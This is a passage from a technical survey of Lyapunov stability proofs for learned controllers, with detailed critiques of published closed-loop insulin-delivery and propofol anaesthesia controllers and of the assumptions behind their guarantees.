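All these methods assume a bound on the error. For a model learned from data, someone has to establish that bound, and the usual training statistics are not enough to do so.

In *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), the controller uses a Lyapunov condition computed from a learned model and tightens it by L_V δ, where L_V is the largest gradient of V in a region and δ is the largest model error there. The proof requires the worst-case error, but training provides only an average. A model that is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of the states and exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of only 0.05, but the running example cannot withstand an error of 0.5.

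Using a single worst-case margin everywhere also loosens the ultimate bound. In the running example on |x| ≤ 0.9, let δ = 0.1. The local margin |x|δ gives an ultimate bound of 0.10. With L_V = 0.9, the uniform margin is 0.09 at every state, and the decrease condition fails below |x| = 0.32, so the bound about triples for the same δ.

Errors measured at test states give a worst-case bound if we also bound how fast the error changes between them. If the error is at most e at the test states, and every other state lies within η of one, then the error is at most e + (L_f + L_m)η everywhere, where L_f and L_m bound the slopes of the true dynamics and the model. L_m can be computed from the network, but the plant is unknown, so L_f has to come from physics or be assumed. In the running example on |x| ≤ 0.9, L_f and L_m for the cubic term are both at most 2.43, so test states 0.02 apart (η = 0.01)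 add about 0.05 to the measured error.

The bound on model error is usually statistical because measurements are noisy and the test states are a sample. Suppose the largest error at 1,000 independent test states is 0.05. With 95% confidence, the error exceeds 0.05 for at most 0.3% of states drawn from the same distribution. The error at those states has no bound, and a trajectory might spend hours among them. Gaussian processes, as used for safe exploration, give a bound that covers every state at once, but only if the assumed complexity of the dynamics is right.

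Error measured on the data does not bound the error outside their range. Suppose the data from the running example cover only |x| ≤ 0.5 and a straight line replaces the cubic term. The least-squares fit is 0.15x, with an error of at most 0.05 on the data. Under u = −x, the fitted loop is dx/dt = −0.85x, which is globally stable. V = x²/2 passes every check on this model at every state, but the real plant escapes to infinity from any state with |x| > 1. The certificate's sublevel set must therefore lie within the range where the error has a known bound. For a patient, it also matters whose data the model came from.

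### When the controller acts on an estimate

If the controller receives x + e instead of x, where e is the estimation error, the running example becomes dx/dt = x³ − x − e. The error acts as a disturbance, so the table above applies unchanged.

Raising the gain can reduce the effect of a disturbance, but not that of an estimation error. With u = −4x, a disturbance of 0.2 leaves an ultimate bound of only 0.05. An estimation error of 0.2 still leaves a bound of 0.20, because the controller cannot detect the error and the higher gain multiplies it too.

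Many estimators start with a large error that then decays. If the loop is input-to-state stable, the state still converges as the error dies away. A local guarantee isn't enough to ensure this. If the running example (with u = −x again) starts at 0.9 and the estimate is too low by 0.5e^(−t), the controller pushes too weakly. The state passes 1 after about 0.3 units of time and escapes while the estimator is still converging.

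With persistent measurement noise, the realistic goal is *practical stability*, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) trains a network to imitate a slower expert controller that plans ahead using estimated states. In simulation, the network brought the system close to the target from all 100 starting states. The proof uses a two-step condition that lets V rise at isolated steps, while an auxiliary function that includes the noise falls throughout the system's approach to the neighbourhood.

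In tests on two robot joints, *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) relaxed the learned stability condition by a small ε, 0.0274 in one case, to account for noise in the measured state. If a condition has the form dV/dt ≤ −λV + ε, V need not fall below ε/λ, so the claim must include an ultimate bound that reflects the relaxation.

### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no useful maximum size. A Lyapunov function can then fall only on average, and the guarantee becomes a probability. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that, if V falls on average throughout the set V < c, the state stays in that set and converges to the target with probability at least

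1 − V(x₀)/c,

where x₀ is the starting state.

Suppose the running example is subject to random disturbances proportional to the deviation, dx = (x³ − x)dt + 0.5x dW, where W is standard Brownian motion. For V = x², the average rate of change is x²(2x² − 1.75), where the 1.75 would be 2 without noise. V falls on average for x² < 0.875, so a trajectory starting at x = 0.5 converges with probability at least 1 − 0.25/0.875, or 71%. With V = x⁴, the region where V falls on average shrinks to x² < 0.625, but the bound improves to 84%. A low bound can therefore result from the choice of V. The 2025 paper combines a quadratic function, which works close to the target, with a neural one that covers starting points farther away.

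Safety-critical uses need much higher probabilities, which severely restricts the starting region. In this example, a 99% guarantee covers starting states only up to 0.09 with V = x² and up to 0.25 with V = x⁴.

Convergence is possible here because the noise vanishes at the target. If the noise persists there, the guarantee needs a time limit. With dx = (x³ − x)dt + 0.1 dW, the average of x² can rise by at most 0.01 per unit of time while |x| ≤ 1. The chance of reaching |x| = 1 from the target within ten units of time is therefore at most 10%. The true chance is far smaller, but it approaches 1 as the time limit grows, however good the controller is.

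### Monitoring V at run time

Since the assumptions behind a certificate may fail in use, engineers can compute V from the measurements and raise an alarm when it rises unexpectedly. In the running example with disturbances up to 0.2, V should fall whenever |x| exceeds 0.21. A rise at |x| = 0.58 means that the effective disturbance exceeds 0.38. The cause could be an external disturbance, a weak actuator or a wrong model, and the rise alone does not show which.

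How much warning this gives depends on the fault. Suppose the constant push of 0.4 begins when the state is at the target. The state passes 0.21, where a rise becomes suspicious, after 0.7 units of time and escapes after about 18. If a backup controller with u = −2x takes over before |x| reaches about 1.3, the state moves back toward the target.

If the model's cubic coefficient is wrong and the true value is 1.5, V still falls at every state inside |x| < 0.82. It rises only outside that range, where the existing controller can no longer bring the state back. An alarm triggered by a rise in V therefore comes too late unless a stronger backup is available. Comparing V's actual rate of fall with the predicted rate reveals the error much earlier. At x = 0.6, where the state is still safe, V falls 28% more slowly than predicted.

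A monitor can also check states the system has not yet reached. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short horizon, and verifies the certificate's conditions there while the system runs. This needs far less computation than verifying the whole state space in advance, and it does not require access to the controller. If the check fails, a verified backup controller can take over, as in the Simplex architecture. The horizon must be longer than the time the backup needs to act, and the predicted region is only as reliable as the error bound used to compute it.

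Noise makes it impractical to test each reading separately. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 288 glucose readings a day would produce about 14 false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence across readings. In its simplest form, such a method keeps a score that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average while the certificate's condition holds. If the condition holds throughout, the chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however long the episode lasts. The paper applies this to barrier functions, with the controller and the barrier fixed during each episode. The 5% bound applies to false alarms and does not limit how long a real fault can go undetected. The monitor is meant to work while the state is still in the safe set.

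A monitor that shares the controller's sensor cannot detect that sensor's bias. If the sensor in the running example reads 0.2 too high, the loop settles at x = −0.209, where the sensor reads −0.009. The computed V is almost zero and steady, so nothing looks wrong. (Parameter drift in an adaptive controller can go unnoticed in the same way, because the tracking error shrinks as the danger grows.) Detecting the bias requires an independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test for a patient wearing a glucose sensor.

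## A published stability proof for insulin delivery, tested against its assumptions

Automated insulin delivery has to cope with delay, unknown disturbances, model error and an actuator that can only lower glucose. De Farias and Bessa published a Lyapunov argument for a neural-network controller that keeps learning while it doses simulated patients, and their simulation results are excellent. The paper gives enough detail to check whether the argument explains the results.

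### What makes glucose hard to control

The simulated patients follow the Identifiable Virtual Patient (IVP) model. Insulin passes through three stages before it affects the blood glucose G:

τ₁ dS/dt = u/C − S
τ₂ dI/dt = S − I
dE/dt = p(kI − E)
dG/dt = −(g + E)G + P + R(t).

Here u is the pump's infusion rate, S and I are the insulin concentrations under the skin and in the blood, and E is the effect of insulin on glucose. P is the body's own glucose production, R is glucose arriving from meals, and g is the rate at which glucose leaves the blood without insulin. C is insulin clearance and k is insulin sensitivity. S, I and E have average time constants of 49, 47 and 94 minutes.

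With these averages, a dose has its strongest effect about two hours after delivery, and more than 90% of its effect is still to come after one hour. Meals act faster. Glucose from a 66 g lunch enters the blood fastest after about 40 minutes, when it adds 2.4 mg/dL per minute. A controller that responds only after glucose rises therefore doses late, and if it compensates with a large dose, much of that dose will still be acting after the meal has been absorbed. These figures and the calculations below follow from the paper's equations and settings but do not appear in the paper.

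Overdosing is more dangerous than underdosing, and the pump cannot reverse it. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that too little insulin causes chronic damage to blood vessels, kidneys and nerves, whereas too much can lead to coma or death. The international target is at least 70% of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with strict limits on time below 70. Insulin sensitivity differs between patients and changes within each patient during the day.

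Patients using insulin delivery systems typically have to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate content, and these estimates are often wrong. De Farias and Bessa wanted to do without announcements.

### The controller and its results

Their controller uses only the glucose error x̃ = G − 110, updated every five minutes. It treats the patient as a first-order plant,

dx/dt = f̂ + b̂u + d,

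where f̂ and b̂ are the designer's estimates and d collects everything they leave out, including meals. A network with eleven Gaussian neurons produces an estimate d̂ = wᵀφ(x̃), and the command is

u = (−f̂ − λx̃ − d̂)/b̂.

The weights follow the learning rule dw/dt = ηx̃φ(x̃) from the adaptive proof in an earlier section, and projection keeps |w| at or below 30,000. Because the method is meant to need no patient model, the paper sets f̂ = 0 and b̂ = 1. It also sets λ = 1 per minute and lowers η from 0.5 on the first day to 0.01 from the eighth day onward. The paper claims to guarantee that glucose converges to within ε/λ of the target, where ε bounds the network's approximation error.

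In the first test, 20 virtual patients ate three unannounced meals a day for seven days, and the network started untrained. Glucose peaked sharply at the start, and the learning phase lasted less than a day. De Farias and Bessa recommend that a health professional supervise this phase in real patients. From the fourth day on, patients spent 96.76% of the time in range, and the lowest glucose was 74.8 mg/dL.

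In a second test, the patients received a constant 50 units of insulin a day for three days, and the network trained on those data before taking over. This avoided the initial peak, but glucose fell as low as 59.9 mg/dL. The statistics for this test include the days of fast learning, unlike those for the first test. In a third test, one patient spent 95.19% of 60 days in range after a three-day learning phase. Mean glucose was 119.6 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 32.0, and glucose never fell below 70.

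### The sign of insulin

In the published peer review, a reviewer of de Farias and Bessa asked why a model-free method has to assume b̂ = 1. This assumption influences the control signal, because it means that insulin *raises* glucose. The paper says that choosing 0 and 1 has no such influence, because they are the neutral elements of addition and multiplication.

When a patient's glucose starts above 110 mg/dL, x̃ is positive, the weights rise from zero, and u = −x̃ − d̂ is negative, which would mean removing insulin. If the pump delivers no insulin instead, glucose in the average virtual patient climbs towards P/g, or about 605 mg/dL.

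*Controle Inteligente para um Pâncreas Artificial utilizando Redes Neurais Artificiais* (Farias, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, uses the same formula and the same b̂, yet the plotted infusion is positive and rises after meals. The simulation program must therefore have differed from the printed formula, most likely by a minus sign. The paper does not specify how it handles the sign or a negative command.

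The missing minus sign is easy to correct, but it reveals a more serious problem with the proof. The paper's algebra works equally well for b̂ = 1 and b̂ = −1, because b̂ cancels when the command is substituted into the plant equation. With one value the controller gives insulin when glucose is high, and with the other it withholds insulin, so a valid proof could not cover both.

### A disturbance that contains the command

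The error lies in the treatment of d. If the true plant is dx/dt = f + bu, then with f̂ = 0

d = f + (b − b̂)u.

So d depends on the command, which depends on the weights. Whenever the network's weights change, the function it is meant to learn changes too. Farias states this dependence explicitly when defining d, but later assumes that a constant vector of ideal weights exists.

For a real first-order plant with a constant b, the proof can be repaired. The designer needs to know the sign of b and give b̂ the same sign. Substituting the command then gives

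dx̃/dt = f − (b/b̂)(λx̃ + d̂),

and multiplying the weight term in V by b/b̂ restores the cancellation. The network now has to learn (b̂/b)f, which no longer contains u.

This repair doesn't work for the virtual patient. The infusion rate does not appear in the equation for dG/dt, so b = 0 and d is dG/dt − b̂u. Holding the average patient at 110 mg/dL takes about 24,500 µU of insulin per minute (1.5 units an hour), while glucose changes by only a few mg/dL per minute. In the paper's units, the "disturbance" d therefore consists almost entirely of the controller's command.

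Meals cause a further problem because the network receives only the current glucose error. Glucose can be 150 and rising after lunch or 150 and falling after a large dose. These situations need different amounts of insulin, but with any fixed set of weights, the network gives the same output for both.

The thesis also tests a second controller, based on sliding-mode control, which adds a fixed-size correction whose direction depends on the sign of the error. Farias concludes that its glucose error and weight error both go to zero, although his bound on dV/dt contains only the glucose error. In the 63-day simulation, he had to reduce the learning rate to stop the weights from varying too much, and glucose had a standard deviation of 35 mg/dL.

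### Putting numbers into the bound

The settings also fail on the plant the proof assumes. With λ = 1 per minute and the command held for five minutes, the error is multiplied by 1 − 5 = −4 at each reading. A patient 10 mg/dL above target would be 40 below it after five minutes and 160 above it after ten. The sampling limit from the previous section requires λ < 0.4 per minute.

On the virtual patient, a simple proportional controller with the right sign is stable near 110 mg/dL for gains up to about 1,200 µU per minute for each mg/dL of error. A gain of λ = 1 is about 1/1,200 of that limit, even though it is 2.5 times too high for the assumed plant.

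We can calculate the network's error from the glucose results. Substituting the command into the plant equation gives

d − d̂ = dx̃/dt + λx̃.

In the 63-day simulation, glucose averaged 9.6 mg/dL above target, with a standard deviation of 32 mg/dL, so the root-mean-square of x̃ was 33 mg/dL. The root-mean-square network error was therefore at least about 33 mg/dL per minute, 14 times the fastest rise that the average lunch causes.

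The claimed bound is correspondingly loose. Glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 4.81% of the time, so if it stays within ε/λ of 110, ε/λ must be at least 70. The bound is symmetric, so it also allows glucose to fall to 40.

Even that bound does not follow from the proof, because a bound that holds at every instant needs an extra term for the weight error, as explained earlier. Two weight vectors of length up to 30,000 can differ by 60,000, and with η = 0.01 the extra term alone is then 600,000 mg/dL, which is too large to have any medical meaning.

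### Why the simulations still look good

At 210 mg/dL, the term λx̃ contributes 100 µU per minute, or 0.4% of the background rate, so the network supplies almost all the insulin. In the first days it accumulates the glucose error until the infusion is about right, much as an integral controller would. By the second week it hardly changes, and three hours at 70 mg/dL above target alter its output by about 1% of the background rate. By then the controller is close to a fixed table that assigns an infusion rate to each glucose level. Freezing its weights and checking the resulting loop on the four-state model with the methods for fixed controllers would be a more promising route to a proof.

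The virtual patients are also easy to control. In the IVP model, any constant infusion brings glucose to a steady level between meals without feedback. If the average patient receives a constant 50 units a day and eats the average meals, the equation for G has an explicit solution. Glucose stays between about 82 and 176 mg/dL, which is 100% time in range without a controller. This calculation leaves out the ±10% daily variation that the paper applies to each parameter. The paper simulates the same infusion for three days in its second test, but reports time in range only for the days that follow.

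A constant infusion would do much worse if patients differed more. In the paper, each parameter has a standard deviation of only 5% between patients, and Farias says he chose the spread heuristically, without a physiological justification. His 200 virtual patients needed 47 units of insulin a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3. *Data-Driven Robust Reinforcement Learning Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Tanzanakis and Lygeros, 2023) uses a more detailed simulator, in which adults with type 1 diabetes needed 49 units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. De Farias and Bessa also do not describe any sensor error or exercise.

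The simulations show that the method can find a workable dose from scratch, without meal announcements, and keep it working for two months as the patient's parameters drift. These results support further testing, but neither they nor the Lyapunov argument shows that the controller would be safe for someone whose insulin needs are far from the average.

### Reinforcement learning for insulin

Tanzanakis and Lygeros trained a policy by reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation on 44 virtual subjects, including children, adolescents and adults with type 2 diabetes. Each subject had six unannounced meals and one exercise session a day. Learning took 53 to 67 days on average, and the groups spent 77% to 83% of that time in range. The final policies then ran for 60 days with meal sizes varying by up to 50% and meal times by up to an hour. Average time in range was 86% to 89%, with less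 than 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL and none below 50.

The paper's theorem gives conditions under which a policy that is optimal for a specially designed cost also tolerates model error. For undiscounted costs, it guarantees local asymptotic stability. With a discount factor γ < 1, it guarantees only that the error is small if γ is close enough to 1. The paper uses γ = 0.95 but doesn't calculate the resulting error.

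The proof's assumptions do not fit insulin delivery. The theorem requires zero glucose to be an equilibrium when the pump is off, but the body produces its own glucose. It also requires the disturbance to depend only on the state, which rules out unannounced meals. The assumed bound on the disturbance is about 9.5 times the size of the state, so at 120 mg/dL it allows an error of more than 1,100 mg/dL in one five-minute step.

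The square of this bound also appears in the cost. As printed, the cost weights squared glucose about 4,400 times as heavily as squared deviation from 120 mg/dL, so it is lowest near zero glucose. The simulated groups averaged 137 to 145 mg/dL, so the published formulas again do not explain the good results. The final robustness check covers only two days of simulated operation and uses a fitted cost function, so it does not verify the condition at every state.

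In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) restrict the learner to setting the background infusion at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the patient's usual rate every five minutes. A standard calculator sets the insulin dose for announced meals, and a separate rule stops the background insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL. The learner trained for 1,500 simulated days on an average patient and then for 30 days on each individual.

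In ten virtual adults, time in range rose from 77.6% under standard therapy to 80.9% when the controller used insulin alone, and to 85.6% when it also had a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The improvement was larger in adolescents, from 55.5% to 65.9% with insulin alone and 78.8% with both hormones. Glucagon lets the controller counteract insulin it has already delivered, which no insulin-only algorithm can do.

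*Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025) uses learning more cautiously, with a reinforcement learner adjusting a fuzzy controller that doses by graded if–then rules. A learner that set doses directly performed well under nominal conditions, but the fuzzy controller looked more promising for stability and robustness.

### A proof that includes the pump's limits

The design by Singh and colleagues comes closer to the real problem. Its model has three states: glucose, insulin action and insulin in the blood. The controller works backwards through them, calculating a desired insulin action from the glucose level, then the amount of insulin in the blood needed to produce that action, and then a pump rate between zero and the pump's maximum.

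The proof is an invariance argument, like those for barrier functions. Six inequalities ensure that no variable can leave its permitted range, for any patient whose parameters lie within given limits and any unannounced meal up to a given size. Some of the inequalities account for the inability to remove insulin once it has been delivered. For example, at the lower glucose limit, the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. With the paper's average parameter value, a resting glucose of 110 mg/dL and a limit of 70 mg/dL, the body raises glucose by 1.12 mg/dL per minute at that limit.

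Two assumptions still weaken the guarantee. The proof assumes that pumped insulin enters the blood immediately, but the system infuses it under the skin, and the IVP model represents its absorption with a time constant of 49 minutes. The proof also assumes that errors in the estimated states never exceed three standard deviations, as calculated by a Kalman filter, a standard statistical estimator. Normally distributed errors exceed that limit about once in 370 readings, or roughly every 31 hours. The filter also uses population-average parameters and has no meal term, so its real errors may be larger than it calculates.

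Singh and colleagues also tested the controller on a 13-state simulator and report that it kept glucose at safe levels across varied meals and patients. Those tests provide evidence about the delays that the theorem does not cover.

### The evidence behind approved systems

When de Farias and Bessa reviewed the field in 2022, three kinds of algorithm had been clinically validated: PID control, model predictive control and fuzzy logic. PID controllers respond to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Model predictive controllers calculate doses by simulating how the patient will respond. Zhu and colleagues name two systems on the market by 2020, the Medtronic 670G and the Tandem Control-IQ, and say both had been shown to improve glucose control.

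Trials in people provide the main evidence for such systems. De Farias and Bessa cite a multicentre randomised crossover trial that compared two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults. A hybrid system adjusts insulin automatically, but the user must still announce meals.

According to *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, the FDA accepts one simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. Its virtual population reproduces the variation between patients that researchers observed in a clinical trial. Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019) compared the virtual patients in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* with real patients under automated control and found that they behaved alike. De Farias and Bessa took the average parameters for the IVP patients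 in their tests from published work, but the spread around those averages has no such support.

Farias cites a study in which Turksoy and colleagues tested a controller without meal announcements in seven real patients. The patients' glucose was in range 70.6% of the time and below range 2.2% of the time. The table lists this result alongside the simulations.

| Controller | Patients | Meals | Time in range |
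|---|---|---|---|
| de Farias and Bessa | 20 virtual | Three a day, unannounced | 96.8% |
| Tanzanakis and Lygeros | 11 virtual adults with type 1 diabetes | Six a day, unannounced | 88.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, insulin only | 10 virtual adults | Announced | 80.9% |
| Turksoy and colleagues | 7 real | Unannounced | 70.6% |

These tests differ too much to rank the controllers, and the 96.8% figure depends as much on the virtual patients as on the algorithm. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues still described fully autonomous glucose control in everyday life as a challenging problem.

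## Anaesthesia, sedation, fluid therapy and muscle stimulation

A pump that infuses the anaesthetic propofol, like an insulin pump, cannot remove a drug once it has been given. Propofol is otherwise easier to control than insulin, because it acts within minutes and an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout and can take over. Physicians have tried Lyapunov-derived propofol controllers on surgical patients, whereas the Lyapunov-based insulin controllers in the previous section ran only in simulation.

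### From the pump to the EEG index

Pharmacologists model the body as a few compartments and assume that a drug mixes instantly within each one. The usual propofol model has three, with x₁ the amount of drug in the blood and well-supplied organs, x₂ the amount in muscle and x₃ the amount in fat:

dx₁/dt = −(a₁₁ + a₂₁ + a₃₁)x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + u
dx₂/dt = a₂₁x₁ − a₁₂x₂
dx₃/dt = a₃₁x₁ − a₁₃x₃.

Here u is the infusion rate, a₁₁ is the rate at which the body eliminates the drug, and the other coefficients are transfer rates. Dividing x₁ by the volume of the first compartment gives the blood concentration c.

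Propofol's effect lags behind its blood concentration because the drug acts in the brain. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* (Billard, 2015) describes the standard way to model this lag, which is to add a fourth compartment of negligible volume called the effect site. Its concentration cₑ follows dcₑ/dt = kₑ(c − cₑ).

The controller's feedback usually comes from the bispectral index (BIS), which condenses the electroencephalogram (EEG) into a number between 100 (awake) and 0 (no electrical activity in the cortex). General surgery calls for 40 to 60. The index follows a saturating curve,

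BIS = 100(1 − cₑ^γ/(cₑ^γ + EC₅₀^γ)),

where EC₅₀ is the concentration that halves the index and γ sets the steepness. With typical values of 5.6 µg/ml and 2.39, one extra µg/ml lowers the index by about 10 points at a target of 50. At 15 µg/ml it lowers the index by only about 1 point, so the signal says little about how severe a large overdose is.

Patients differ in both parts of the model. *Control Law Design for Propofol Infusion to Regulate Depth of Hypnosis* (Khaqan, Bilal and colleagues, 2016) lists response curves for five surgical patients. By those curves, a BIS of 50 requires 5.0 to 7.2 µg/ml of propofol, depending on the patient. If all five were kept at 5.0 µg/ml, one would have a BIS of about 80, which is close to awake. The distribution models differ even more. For a 70 kg adult, two widely used models in Billard's table have blood compartments of 16 and 4.3 litres, so 100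 mg of propofol gives starting concentrations of 6 and 23 µg/ml respectively. Billard cautions that such models are inaccurate in the first minutes, because real mixing takes time.

### What changes when amounts cannot be negative

A linear function cannot normally serve as V, because it is negative on one side of the target. Drug amounts are never negative, though, so the total amount in the body, M = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, is zero only when no drug is left. Adding the three equations cancels every transfer between compartments:

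dM/dt = −a₁₁x₁ + u.

With the pump off, M never rises. It stops falling momentarily if the blood is clear while muscle and fat still hold drug, but unequal weights fix this. Haddad, Volyanskyy and Bailey, in *Neuroadaptive Output Feedback Control for Automated Anesthesia with Noisy EEG Measurements*, presented in 2008, use the rates a₁₁ = 0.119, a₂₁ = 0.112, a₁₂ = 0.055, a₃₁ = 0.0419 and a₁₃ = 0.0033 per minute at low concentrations. For V = x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5x₃ they give

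dV/dt = −0.042x₁ − 0.028x₂ − 0.0017x₃,

which is negative whenever any drug remains. For a linear model with n compartments, this kind of proof needs only n weights and n inequalities, instead of a full matrix P.

The equation for M also gives a safety bound: whatever the patient's transfer rates, the amount of drug in the body can never exceed the starting amount plus the dose infused. If the body starts drug-free and the pump may deliver at most 200 mg in the first ten minutes, the blood concentration in a 16-litre compartment cannot exceed 12.5 µg/ml over that time. In *Neuroadaptive Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Nonnegative Dynamical Systems*, Volyanskyy, Haddad and Bailey design a controller that guarantees such limits on both the infusion rate and its integral over time.

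Anaesthesia needs a target above zero, and deviations from that target can have either sign. V must then be quadratic again, and the proof has to cover the periods when the pump is off. Haddad, Hayakawa and Bailey (2006), in *Adaptive control for nonlinear compartmental dynamical systems with applications to clinical pharmacology*, show how. One compartment is enough to see the idea. Let dx/dt = −ax + u, with target x\* and the constant infusion u\* = ax\* that maintains it. Write e = x − x\*. The controller computes û = φ − ke, where φ is a learned background rate that starts non-negative, and the pump delivers û or zero, whichever is larger. Take

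V = e²/2 + (φ − u\*)²/(2γ), with dφ/dt = −γe,

where γ is now the learning rate, and pause learning whenever û is negative. While the pump runs, the usual cancellation leaves dV/dt = −(a + k)e². The pump stops only when there is too much drug, so e is positive, and then

dV/dt = −ae² − u\*e,

which is negative too. The pump's limit therefore does no harm to the proof, provided the body clears the drug by itself.

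With several compartments, the 2006 proof needs V to be a sum of separate terms, one for each compartment, so that when the pump is off the proof can rely on the sign of the blood compartment's error alone. Haddad and colleagues point out that stable linear compartmental models always have a suitable V, a weighted sum of squares, but nonlinear ones may not.

The proof does not limit how long an overdose lasts. In the 2008 model, in which propofol also slows its own clearance, a patient at twice the target concentration has a BIS of about 16. With the pump off, the blood concentration takes at least 26 minutes to fall back to the target.

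### A backstepping design, one square at a time

In backstepping, the designer constructs V and the controller together. The designer treats one state as the input to another, calculates the value that state should have, and adds a term to V for its deviation from that value. Khaqan and colleagues apply backstepping to propofol in four steps. Let r be a constant target for the drug in muscle.

1. Let e₂ = x₂ − r and V = e₂²/2. If the amount in the blood were α₁ = (a₁₂r − k₁e₂)/a₂₁, the muscle error would decay. The real amount differs from α₁ by e₁ = x₁ − α₁, so dV/dt = −(a₁₂ + k₁)e₂² + a₂₁e₁e₂.
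2. Add half the square of an effect-site error. A suitable reference for the effect site makes its contribution a negative square plus another product containing e₁.
3. Do the same for fat.
4. Add e₁²/2. The infusion rate finally appears in the derivative, and the controller chooses it to cancel all three products.

What remains is minus a weighted sum of the four squared errors, so every error converges to zero in the model.

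The algebra is sound, but it does not prove control of BIS. Khaqan and colleagues describe the first error as the deviation from the desired BIS, yet their equation for it describes drug in muscle. Converting a desired BIS into a muscle target requires knowing the patient's own response curve, which feedback is supposed to make unnecessary. The control law also contains the amounts of drug in blood, muscle and fat, none of which anyone can measure during surgery.

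The printed law has no lower limit on the infusion rate either. If the paper's first patient is steady at a BIS of 50 and the anaesthetist abruptly changes the target to 60, the patient needs 17% less drug, but the formula then gives a negative infusion rate for any non-negative gains. A real pump would stop at zero, so the cancellation in step 4 would fail.

In simulations based on data from five real patients, the controller brought all five into the 40–60 range, with negligible error after about 150 seconds. The controller used each patient's own parameters, so the simulations did not test the design's weakest assumption, which concerns patient variation.

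### The neural adaptive controllers and their trials

Haddad, Bailey and their collaborators developed two families of controllers for patients with unknown parameters. The 2006 adaptive controller provably brings the drug amounts to their targets, but its gains are guaranteed only to stay bounded. It needs to know the error in the blood compartment. *Neural network adaptive output feedback control for intensive care unit sedation* (2007) replaced this controller with a neural network that works from measured outputs, which weakened the guarantee from convergence to an ultimate bound.

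The group ran eleven clinical trials of the adaptive controller and seven of the neural controller during surgery at the Northeast Georgia Medical Center. The 2008 paper reports "excellent regulation of unconsciousness" but gives no error figures. If each trial involved one patient and all seven neural trials succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. The trials also showed that both controllers needed to handle noise in the EEG signal.

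The 2008 version adds a low-pass filter and assumes only that the noise is bounded. Two sets of 24 neurons receive delayed values of the filtered BIS and of the infusion rate. Haddad and colleagues simulated it on one 70 kg patient for an hour, with EC₅₀ jumping from 5.6 to 7.2 µg/ml after 15 minutes and returning to 5.6 after 30. They plot the result but don't report an error value.

The theorem of Haddad and colleagues does not cover this simulation. It assumes that a constant infusion would hold the patient at the target and bring the patient there from any starting state. In the simulated patient, propofol lowers cardiac output, which multiplies every transfer and elimination rate by 64/(64 + c³), where c is the propofol concentration in µg/ml. Elimination is therefore proportional to 64c/(64 + c³), which peaks at c = 3.2 µg/ml and then falls. Holding the target of 5.6 µg/ml takes 2.8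 mg per minute, but if all the compartments hold slightly too much drug, the body eliminates less than the pump delivers and propofol accumulates without limit. If the same infusion starts in a drug-free patient, the concentration levels off at 1.6 µg/ml, with a BIS of about 95. Haddad and colleagues say their settings probably exaggerate the effect on cardiac output but are not biologically unrealistic.

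The stated conclusion is also weak. It guarantees only that BIS eventually stays within some positive ε of 50. Since the noise-free index lies between 0 and 100, ε = 50 satisfies this for every controller, including one that is switched off. A useful guarantee would need to specify an ε well below 10, because the surgical range extends only 10 points on either side of 50.

The simulated brain also responds unusually fast. Haddad and colleagues write that the effect site takes a few minutes to catch up with the blood, but at their rate of 3.47 per minute it closes half the gap in 12 seconds. In Khaqan and colleagues' model this takes about a minute and a half, and a longer lag limits how high the controller's gains can be.

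### Artefacts and surgical stimulation

Haddad and Bailey (2009) argue in *Closed-loop control for intensive care unit sedation* that Lyapunov methods eliminate the risk of unstable cases and give regulators mathematical proofs, but this holds only for patients and signals that meet the methods' assumptions. In the operating room, the signal may be more likely than the patient to violate them. Haddad and Bailey report that noise can change EEG signals by 10% to 20%. Ventilators, pacemakers and electric cautery interfere with the signal, and muscle activity can raise BIS falsely.

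A false rise in the BIS reading is dangerous because the controller responds by giving more drug. The low-pass filter removes fluctuations that last less than about a second, but muscle activity can last much longer. If muscle activity adds 10 points for long enough, the monitor reads 50 while the true index is 40, and the drug concentration in the 2008 model is 18% too high. When the noise is severe, the BIS monitor produces no signal, which leaves the controller without feedback.

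Surgery is a large disturbance. Billard cites estimates that half of patients lose consciousness at 4 µg/ml of propofol, but that it takes 10 µg/ml to prevent half from responding to the first incision. Opioids reduce the amount needed, which makes some trials hard to interpret. Haddad and Bailey describe a closed-loop system by Struys and colleagues that kept BIS close to its target in patients also receiving a high fixed dose of the opioid remifentanil. Critics pointed out that the opioid had blunted the response to surgery, so the controller had little to correct.

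The same review gives results for a PID controller that Absalom and colleagues tested on ten patients. The median absolute error was 8.0% of the target, but BIS oscillated in three patients, and anaesthesia was clinically inadequate in one. Because the median can be good even when some patients do badly, the most important trial reports for safety are those that describe each patient.

### Sedation outside the operating room

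In intensive care it is less clear what the controller should measure. Most patients need to be calm rather than unconscious, and Haddad and Bailey report high BIS values in some comatose patients. Nurses usually score sedation by observation, which gives a controller only occasional, subjective readings. Overdosing is also easy to miss, because its most common sign is weak breathing and a ventilator is already breathing for the patient.

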